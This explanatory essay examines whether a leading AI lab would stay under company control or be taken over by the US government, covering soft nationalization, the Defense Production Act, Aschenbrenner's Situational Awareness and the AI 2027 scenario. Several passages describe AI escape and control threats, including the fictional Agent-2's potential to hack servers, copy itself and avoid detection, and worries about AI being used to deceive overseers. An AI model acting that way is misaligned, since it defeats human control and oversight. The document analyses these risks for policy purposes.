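# Company control and state takeover of the leading AI lab in scenarios of advanced AI

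## What it means for a company to keep the leading AI lab or for the state to absorb it

The leading AI lab is the company or project that has the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026 the main American candidates are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their executives decide which systems to train, whom to sell them to and when to stop. Many people who write about the future of AI doubt that this arrangement can last until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed even the most capable people. They think a government will not leave such systems to a company. Others expect the company to keep control of the lab or to run it jointly with government officials.

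A leading AI lab could have the same engineers, buildings and model weights (the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained model) whether a company or a government runs it, but different people would decide how to use its models. If the lab finishes a model that can break into most of the world's computer networks, someone has to choose whether to sell access, use the model in-house to build a better one, or lock it away. In a company, the chief executive and a handful of colleagues make that choice, and they answer to a board and to investors. In a government lab, an official makes it, answers to a president, and may prefer to hand the model to an intelligence agency and never announce it.

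### What a written scenario can show

No government has yet taken over a leading AI lab, so much of the thinking about how it might happen comes as scenario narratives, which are dated, step-by-step stories of a possible future written to test assumptions or to forecast. These stories are easier to check than a general claim that the state will eventually step in, because the writer has to specify when the state acts, who signs the order, and who takes part in decisions afterwards. Readers can then notice if nobody in the story has the legal power to do what the plot requires.

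Readers cannot tell how likely a scenario is from the story alone. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power), even though each step is likely. Several similar scenarios are not independent observations either, since their authors often read one another. Scenarios are evidence of what their authors find plausible, and sometimes not even that. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the United States government has gathered AGI development into a single project under its direct control and works out seven safeguards for it, but takes no position on whether this will or should happen.

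### Who has the final say

The outcomes in these stories differ in who has the final say over the most capable systems. In company retention, the lab's executives keep it. In state absorption, a government gains it, with or without owning the company. In joint control, executives and officials share it through a body such as a committee on which both sit. The people who matter here are the decision circle, the few whose agreement the lab needs to train, deploy, redirect or stop its most capable systems.

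The best test of who controls the lab is who would prevail in two disputes. In the first, the chief executive wants to deploy a model and the responsible official wants to hold it back. In the second, the official orders a deployment and the chief executive refuses. If the executive would prevail in both, the company has kept the lab, and if the official would, the state has absorbed it. If neither can act until the other agrees or a committee votes, they control it jointly. Some arrangements give a mixed result. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a product off the market but cannot order a firm to invent one. A lab under that sort of regulator would still count as company-run, because its executives would still control training, internal use and the choice of what to build next. Internal use may matter more than sales for a system that can help build its own successor.

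Ownership is a poor test of whether a company or the state controls a lab. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes an arrangement in which a government would own part of an AI firm without controlling it. The government would hold non-voting shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), collect the returns in a public fund and leave management to the firm. A state can also direct companies it does not own. During the Korean War, the US government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production without needing to own the mills, as Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

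Kalash concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun, counting equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government orders as part of it. That is true only if nationalization is defined broadly, because a company can take public money, sell to the army and still release its next model over the government's objection.

### The degrees of state control

Several arrangements fall between an ordinary private lab and a state-owned one, and American governments have tried most of them in other industries. They appear below in order of how deeply each involves the government in the company. A government can skip some of them or adopt several at once.

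| Degree | What officials can do | American precedent | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buy systems and bargain over terms, as a large customer does | Federal contracts with Palantir, a data-analysis firm | The company |
| Security clearances | Vet staff and bar individuals from sensitive work | Defense contractors | The company, choosing among people whom officials accept |
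| Officials inside the company | Watch training runs, tests and incidents as they happen | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants | The company, under observation |
| Power to block a release | Refuse permission to put a model on the market | Drug approval | The government for release, the company for the rest |
| Joint management | Take part in decisions on strategy and operations | War Industries Board, First World War | Both |
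| Compelled reallocation of resources | Order work, or move chips and data-center time between firms | Metals in the Korean War | The government, over whatever depends on those resources |
| Ownership | Appoint the board and, through it, the chief executive | Conrail, the railroad company, 1976 | The government, if its shares carry control |

Two of these degrees, control over security clearances and control over computing power, are easy to underrate. If a chief executive needs a clearance to see her own lab's work, whoever grants clearances can exclude her from decisions without changing her job title. Officials who control computing power can constrain a lab without sitting on its board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government might monopolize the chips that large training runs require, which would amount to a ban on such runs outside its own project. The other labs would remain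 private but could not train large models. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Soft nationalization, an idea that entered the debate in 2024, covers most of this range. It means that the government gradually gains control through contracts, rules, clearances and oversight, without ownership. Its proponents list thirteen groups of policy levers, from reporting duties to government seats on a lab's board. They expect Washington to use more of these as national security concerns grow, to combine them as each situation demands, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

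The proponents were arguing against a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He had predicted an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program in which the United States built the atomic bomb, and called it the Project. Their first objection was scale. By their count, the AI industry of 2024 had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and it already affected the whole economy. None of this was true of nuclear research when the state took charge of it. Several leading labs belonged to corporations worth over $1 trillion each, which had built their business plans around the labs' models. Separating a lab from its parent company would wreck those plans and lead shareholders to sue. Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion, and it is hard to see how a government would buy it.

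A takeover would also face a political objection, because American policymakers tend to credit private competition for their country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead if they ended the competition. Finally, the proponents think officials could get most of what they want from a mix of measures short of a takeover, with far fewer drawbacks.

This last argument is the strongest, because a government that can already vet the staff, read the test results and stop a release has little to gain from owning shares. A high price is an obstacle only to buying, and legal resistance may fade in an emergency. The case is therefore much stronger against state ownership than against state command. A crash program that worked through contracts with the labs and left their shareholders in place would avoid most of the objections, and the original Manhattan Project relied heavily on private contractors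 such as DuPont. The three short scenarios that the proponents use to illustrate their view also involve little state ownership. The government buys a firm outright only once, in 2035, and that firm is a biotech startup, presumably one the Treasury can afford, whose software makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

The term fits poorly when government involvement is light. Nearly every American industry is regulated, and many firms sell to the government, but people don't call them partly nationalized. One proponent has conceded that the label doesn't fit monitoring and oversight well. It fits better once officials can block the company's decisions.

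Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, expressed a similar view in Ufberg's 2026 *Fast Company* article, *What AI nationalization could really look like*. He said that nationalization comes in degrees and that buying a company outright is the bluntest form. He thought a purchase implausible, partly because the leading firms have become so expensive and partly because the government would probably damage the company it was trying to control. He thought the government was more likely to use procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House.

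Hammond also distinguished control of AI companies from the financial gains from AI. He saw a plausible case for nationalizing part of those gains through a sovereign wealth fund, so that they would not all go to a small group of investors. Such a fund can leave the same people making a lab's decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies, which Hammond did not endorse, would change who makes those decisions, because the public's shares would come with votes and board seats.

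### What the Defense Production Act allows

Much of the discussion of how the government could compel AI companies concerns the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the President prioritize contracts and allocate resources for national defense. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the President uses the DPA to move rivals' computing power to the leading lab. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

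The simplest power is the priority order. The Congressional Research Service explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials attach a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract, which the supplier must then fill ahead of its other business. A priority order to an AI lab would give the government the same model that other customers get, only sooner. Rozenshtein considers the power well established, and agencies already use it to buy software.

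Title I also lets the President require a capable firm to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. His authority here is less certain. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. Chips and data-center time easily fit that description, but a trained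 model fits it less well because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements, which the Conference Board, a business research group, describes as a way for private companies to coordinate when antitrust and contract law might otherwise prevent it. Rival labs could perhaps use one to share security measures or even pool computing power. Title VII also lets the government gather information from industry, a power the Biden administration used to require labs to report on their training runs. It also provides for a reserve of business executives whom the government can call into service.

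None of these powers lets an official appoint a lab's chief executive or confiscate its weights. The act originally included an authority to requisition, but that authority lapsed on June 30, 1953, as Levin (2025) noted in testimony for Congress. A president who wanted to seize a lab today would need authority from another law.

In Rozenshtein's analysis, the act's reach over an AI model depends on what the government asks for. If a lab's contracts forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons and officials demand the model without that restriction, they can argue that they want an existing product on different terms, since the weights do not change. The allocation power's broad wording about conditions supports this argument. The lab can reply that it sells the model to nobody on such terms, so the unrestricted version is a product it does not make. Federal regulations give this reply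 some support, because a firm may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open, with the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoring the government.

The government would have a weaker legal case for demanding that the lab retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies hold that the DPA can force a firm to supply things it does not ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not. Courts have also grown skeptical of agencies that derive vast powers from ambiguous statutes, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. The government does have a textual argument, because the act's definition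 of services covers the development of critical technology, but the nearest precedent weighs against it. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though under a different statute that gave the government a weaker claim. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's training choices count as expression, a question the courts have not settled.

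A company may give in to the government long before a court rules. Refusing a DPA order carries criminal penalties, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency halt. Baker observes that the government sometimes has enough leverage just because it could use the power. The act's influence is therefore hard to trace, since the government can gain the final say without issuing an order.

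Most of the act's powers are also temporary and were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a bill text dated August 2, would move the date to December 11. GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) that a stopgap law running to December 11 was signed in early September. If the final law kept the extension, Congress must act again within weeks of the November elections. If the powers lapsed, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones.

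A House bill that passed committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The President declares national emergencies himself, so this limit may be weaker than it appears.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare a story about 2027 with an event of 2026 by asking four questions. What event or discovery triggered a government or company to change who was in control? What instrument did that government or company use? Who made the decisions afterwards? Who lost a say in them?

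In one of the soft nationalization scenarios, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China has made breakthroughs in AI-controlled drone swarms, and the news leaks to the press. In response, the government requires labs to commit substantial resources to military work, demands clearances for key researchers and restricts the sharing of research abroad. It also introduces permits for advanced chips and places its own representatives on the labs' boards.

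The scenario is much vaguer about who decides afterwards. It does not specify how many board seats the government gets. A single government director can object but be outvoted, while a majority could dismiss the chief executive, so the outcome could be a company that keeps the lab under heavy regulation, joint control, or state absorption. The scenario is clearer about who loses a say. Researchers can no longer choose their collaborators, export rules shut out foreign partners, and private directors must share the board with the state.

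## Situational Awareness: a government project takes over the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay follows AI from the chatbots of 2024 to superintelligence in 2030. He predicts that the United States government will be in charge of the country's AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as inevitable, though he spends much of the chapter arguing that the alternatives are worse.

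### From alarm to a secured site

Aschenbrenner expected that by about 2025 or 2026 AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and solve problems better than people with doctorates. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would grow more worried and start to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, might speed this up. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs would be a major part of what prompted the government to act.

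When the government acts in Situational Awareness, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electric power, and a group of democracies forms a coalition. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, the core research team of a few hundred people moves to a secure location, and the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. An intelligence explosion occurs in 2028 or 2029, when AI systems do the AI research themselves and progress becomes extremely fast, and superintelligence follows by 2030.

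Aschenbrenner cites two precedents for such an abrupt change. In late February 2020 few American officials took the coronavirus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of annual national output. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee responsible ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort did not begin until that December.

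These cases show that the federal government can appear inactive for a long time and then act very quickly. They are weaker evidence that it will take control of other organizations. Hospitals and vaccine makers stayed under their own management when they received pandemic money, and AI labs could do the same after a sudden, large increase in federal funding.

### A contractor under national command

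In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares the likely relationship between the government and the AI labs to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the army to employ AI researchers directly, though he allows that it might. The government, the labs and the big cloud computing companies might form a joint venture through defense contracts, which would effectively make the work a national security project. The labs might agree to this more or less voluntarily, as they did to safety commitments at the White House in 2023. He calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but aren't allowed to possess a finished one.

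He also expects the companies to get much of their business back. Once the most dangerous period has passed, he thinks, the firms in the consortium can develop civilian uses of superintelligence for private profit, much as Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

The comparison with Boeing understates how much the labs would give up. Boeing can decline a contract and chooses which airliners to design. A lab inside the Project would have combined with its rivals and would no longer decide what to train next. Officials would win any dispute with its chief executive over a release, so this is state absorption even if the shareholders keep every share. The Project would use the same tools as soft nationalization, but in a single crash program.

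### The case for government command

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone makes a government-run project necessary. A thief could easily copy a lab's model weights, and he expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing them its first priority as AGI approaches. He thinks no private company can withstand a great power's full effort. Adequate protection, in his view, would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for secret material, and physical defense of the data centers, much of which only a government can supply.

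There is some evidence that private AI facilities are poorly secured. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, describes a visit with former special forces operators to an AI data center that had cost about $2 billion. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. But weak private security is a reason for the state to guard the labs, which it can do without deciding what they train. State control doesn't guarantee security either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

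The military argument is that if a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, then building superintelligence is a defense project, whoever nominally owns it. Aschenbrenner grants that AI has civilian uses, but replies that nuclear technology did too.

Situational Awareness argues that no private chief executive should have sole command of a weapon like superintelligence, because democracies have decided that elected governments control the armed forces, and because an executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. A footnote adds that the executive wouldn't need the staff to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them. The conclusion is hard to resist if one accepts the premise about what superintelligence can do. But it rules out only sole command by an executive,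 so a committee of executives and officials would satisfy it as well as a government takeover would.

Aschenbrenner then argues for state control on the basis of the government's record. He says the Constitution, the courts and the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, and that the armed forces could already seize power but do not. The labs' own safeguards, in his view, collapsed the first time they were tested. He means the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, recounted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that scores his predictions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and about 700 employees threatened to resign. Within five days Altman was back and the board had new members.

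But his footnote about the staff also applies to the state. Generals can restrain a president by refusing orders because a president needs people to carry them out. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a refusal matters much less, and two centuries of experience with human subordinates are a poor guide. Harris and Harris, who want the country to prepare for a national project, concede something close to this. They think the constitutional checks have lasted well but were not designed for power on this scale.

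Situational Awareness also argues for a government project on safety grounds. Competing labs have a reason to cut corners, and even if the United States is ahead, no single lab can use that lead to slow down for safety while its rivals press on. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command to make that choice. He admits that he isn't confident the government would make it competently, and claims only that startups would do worse.

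### Who enters the decision circle

The chapter's comparison with nuclear weapons implies a hierarchy with the President at the top, national security officials below and, under them, whoever the government appoints to run the Project, though the chapter doesn't set this out explicitly. Aschenbrenner illustrates the last role with a photograph of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, beside General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole Manhattan Project. He suggests that key officials should need Senate confirmation.

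Situational Awareness names no lab leader who keeps a position in the government project. Companies remain as contractors. The government could presumably appoint a lab's chief executive to a post, but it could also withdraw the appointment. The core researchers continue their work but lose much of their freedom, including some of their freedom to leave. Lab boards, investors and employees outside the core team would have no obvious say.

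Situational Awareness gives Congress a somewhat larger role than it had in the Second World War, when neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner says that the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and he expects Congress to take part because the Project would need so much money. But Congress would appropriate funds and confirm officials mostly at the start. He doesn't explain how Congress could stop the Project later, or which members would see its secret results.

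Situational Awareness mentions the courts only in a list of institutions that have stood the test of time. It doesn't say who could sue over a secret program, or what happens to a lab that declines to merge. The second omission is serious because the Defense Production Act's requisition power has lapsed. Without a new law, the government would have to use contracts and chips to pressure the lab into merging.

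Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as one model for working with allies. In that agreement, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind to the new alliance, and Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. Aschenbrenner expects the inner alliance to provide checks on the use of superintelligence. The same terms as the Quebec Agreement would give Britain a veto over some attacks, but he does not say whether an ally could also block a training run. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the chain of command would function.

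### States as customers of strategic technology

Even if AGI becomes essential to military power, it doesn't follow that the government will take over the labs. By the same reasoning, one would have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity, because every tank and missile depends on electric power, as do the factories that make them. Yet private firms developed and spread most of it. Steel, explosives, computing and jet engines are similar cases. Governments depend on them but are usually customers, and often not the largest.

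The government can leave the early stages of production open to everyone and guard only the last few, because the secrets lie near the end. A rival with plenty of electricity and good jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the particular blueprints and engineers. A forecast based on nuclear weapons relies on an outlier, because the state directly oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

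AGI resembles one or the other of the two depending on how much a user must add to a trained model before it is useful in war. If an army has to supply secret data, special tools and detailed instructions, it can buy the same model as everyone else and protect the additions. Aschenbrenner's own evidence from 2024 fits this case. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real-world programming when it worked alone, and between 14 and 23 percent when a startup's software organized its work. But if a model can plan and carry out a major cyberattack on request, the model is already the weapon and the army has little to add.

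Defenders of the forecast can also point out that AI, unlike electricity, has a single expensive step whose result fits on a disk. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, but a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit for almost nothing. That gives the government a strong interest in the labs' security at every stage, and it makes the training cluster a natural point of control, as uranium enrichment is for nuclear weapons. I think this is enough to defend the prediction of deep government involvement, but the prediction of government command still needs the separate argument about chief executives.

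The comparison with nuclear weapons is still disputed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that the comparison is weak because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could control, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit, and methods spread through published papers. This difference counts most heavily against Aschenbrenner's hope of keeping superintelligence from other countries. It also means that a takeover could come too late. If officials become alarmed only after several firms and countries have comparable models and enough chips to run them, taking over the leading lab would give the government just one of several competitors.

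### Whether the race defeats its own purpose

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the case for a race and ask what else it implies. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It also assumes that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

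On those assumptions, an American project gives China and Russia a reason to stop it before it succeeds, through sabotage or a limited strike on data centers and chip plants. Rivals who are racing already understand the stakes, so Washington can't count on their ignorance to prevent an attack. Hiding the project may not work either, since Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked thought its energy use would give it away. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to have a lead it could use for safety. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because rivals who can't keep pace by spying have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

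The same assumptions raise the risk that the builders lose control of the system. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that can defeat the armies of great powers would be especially dangerous. The few people who command such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, which could threaten the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner hopes a race would preserve.

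A defender might answer that racing is dangerous but unavoidable because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

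If a state believes with probability *p* that its rival will hold back, restraint has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But this result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If a state values that at 12, racing is better whatever its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The three dangers are the reason to think the true value is low, but someone who expects the United States to win safely and use its power well will put it much higher.

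The two sides also disagree about whether governments could trust each other even modestly. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the enormous data centers a project would need, and they see political will as the main obstacle. Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite China's nuclear buildup and Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles, and they think tamper-proof monitoring built into chips is years away.

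None of this shows that the Project won't happen, since governments sometimes do self-defeating things. The critique also applies more to racing than to government control. Private labs that raced to superintelligence would provoke the same fears abroad, and a government could take over a lab to slow it down.

### How Gladstone AI would organize a project

Harris and Harris address the question of organization that Aschenbrenner left open. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. Many of them are anonymous and much of the text is blacked out, so outsiders can't check some of the most alarming claims.

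Harris and Harris think that if a single department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear nonproliferation. The intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command would support it. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI research from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want a public-private partnership in which the labs build the systems and the department supervises at a high level, while closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command.

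They split the costs in a similar way. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost considerably more per year. Private investors would pay for more capable models and receive the profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and control research, preferably with money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year.

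In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars. Harris and Harris think Congress would approve such sums only after warning shots so severe that it would be too late to start a project with reasonable security. Data centers take years to build, and their builders can't add protection against a great power afterwards. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's order of events, in which alarm comes first and the secured site later, may not work.

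Their greatest worry about a successful project is the people in charge of it. An official appointed for a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, and might use the AI to deceive or persuade anyone who tried to intervene. They want checks set up in advance, including the ability to halt development after a serious security breach, after evidence that the AI will be too hard to control, or when oversight is close to failing. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because some labs now filter what officials hear through their policy teams. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. Once an AI became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

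For the rest, they take nuclear weapons as a model, since commanders have limited authority to act without the President in some circumstances. A project could likewise list the decisions that a small group may make quickly and refer the others to someone more democratically accountable. They recognize that the analogy has limits. A nuclear crew chooses little beyond whether to launch and at what, while the user of an AI can type any instruction, so the project would need a way to approve instructions.

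The result looks more like joint control than Aschenbrenner's chain of command, because the labs keep doing the daily work and the government can stop it. Harris and Harris leave the hardest questions open, including how many people must approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. Their plan also includes active operations to delay China's AI program, the kind of conflict Katzke and Futerman warn about. Harris and Harris answer that private labs on the verge of superintelligence would provoke retaliation anyway.

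### The forecast in December 2026

| Step in the forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials take alarm and discuss a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Partly happened |
| The leading labs merge | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |
| Congress appropriates trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | No separate date | Has not happened |
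| The core team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |
| Intelligence explosion | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

As early as November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A year later, President Trump's Genesis Mission order used similar language, but it directed the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science and left the private labs alone. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 on voluntary testing of frontier models and early government access to them.

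The institutional changes that Aschenbrenner predicted have not happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, last updated in August 2026, finds no merger, no trillions of dollars and no coalition, and notes that export controls on chips loosened when he had expected them to tighten. It finds more support for his forecasts about computing and energy, and it treats growing defense contracts as a milder version of the Project. Late in the year, Ackerman (2026) was still calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

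Whether the forecast has begun to come true depends on how it is read. Aschenbrenner wrote that the national security state would become heavily involved "in one form or another", and on a generous reading, military contracts and early access to models could count as the beginning of that. But he also predicted that the government would be in charge, and contracts that leave executives free to refuse don't put it in charge. On this stricter reading, the forecast is unfulfilled, with two years left.

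Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, and his expectations for the technology have become more aggressive. He predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028" in his November 2026 letter to investors, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The fund had just lost 65 percent in a quarter and he backs Anthropic in the letter, so he has a financial stake in what he predicts. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming* reports that he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to earn more than $1 trillion together in 2027, and that he predicts superhuman AI by 2028 "barring a regulatory ban".

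Revenue on that scale is compatible with a defense consortium that still sells to civilians, but it suggests two companies still operating as businesses. The new date also leaves the government less time to prepare. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wanted it to have a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare its officials and build a working merged organization. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a project that starts in 2027 would have about a year for all of this, and one that starts in late 2028 might come too late to do any of it.

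## AI 2027: the company stays, and officials join its management

Aschenbrenner expected officials to take command of the labs. In *AI 2027*, a scenario forecasters published in April 2025, ten months after his essay, the government considers doing this but settles for less control (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The scenario covers 2025 to 2030 in dated steps and follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American lab is ahead. Its American competitors trail it by three to nine months, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, also fictional. OpenBrain names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and each one helps to build the next. By September 2027 the company makes a year's worth of normal progress in AI methods every week.

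### From a defense contract to a guarded lab

The government first gains some control over OpenBrain through a contract. In late 2026, the Defense Department starts buying hacking, data analysis and research work directly from the company. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of federal contract exempt from most purchasing rules, with the government's highest priority rating. They aren't at all confident that this is the most likely arrangement and chose it to be concrete. The government later adds to the contract each time it wants more control.

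In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company keeps the model in-house and lets only a small group know what it can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 OpenBrain staff in this group, including ten executives and ten researchers working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. They also count 50 officials, none of them a judge or a member of Congress. Of these officials, 15 come from the White House and the rest from the Defense and Energy Departments, the federal cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute.

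OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to the government in February. Its leaders think that only the executive branch could still stop them, and that it might find out about the model anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The company would also benefit from good relations with the White House, which can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

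The officials care most about Agent-2's hacking. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies of it at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The technology industry leaders advising him argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He accepts this and only adds security requirements to the contract.

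In *AI 2027*, the President decides against a takeover because his trusted technology advisers come from the industry he would be nationalizing. A president with different advisers might have decided otherwise. At this point, the scenario doesn't mention the price of the companies or the threat of lawsuits, which proponents of soft nationalization thought would deter a takeover.

The new security rules come too late to prevent a theft that same month. Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Aschenbrenner had thought that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might help bring about a government project,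 but in *AI 2027* even the theft of the weights does not lead to one.

In May the contract starts requiring everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to some who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. AI does so much of the work by then that losing these employees does OpenBrain little harm. The rule also removes some of the people most likely to object when the company takes risks.

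America's allies know even less. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government doesn't learn about the models OpenBrain uses internally.

By July the trailing American companies see that they are losing and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. Its early openness with the White House has put it in a better position than rivals who might have been equally willing to cooperate.

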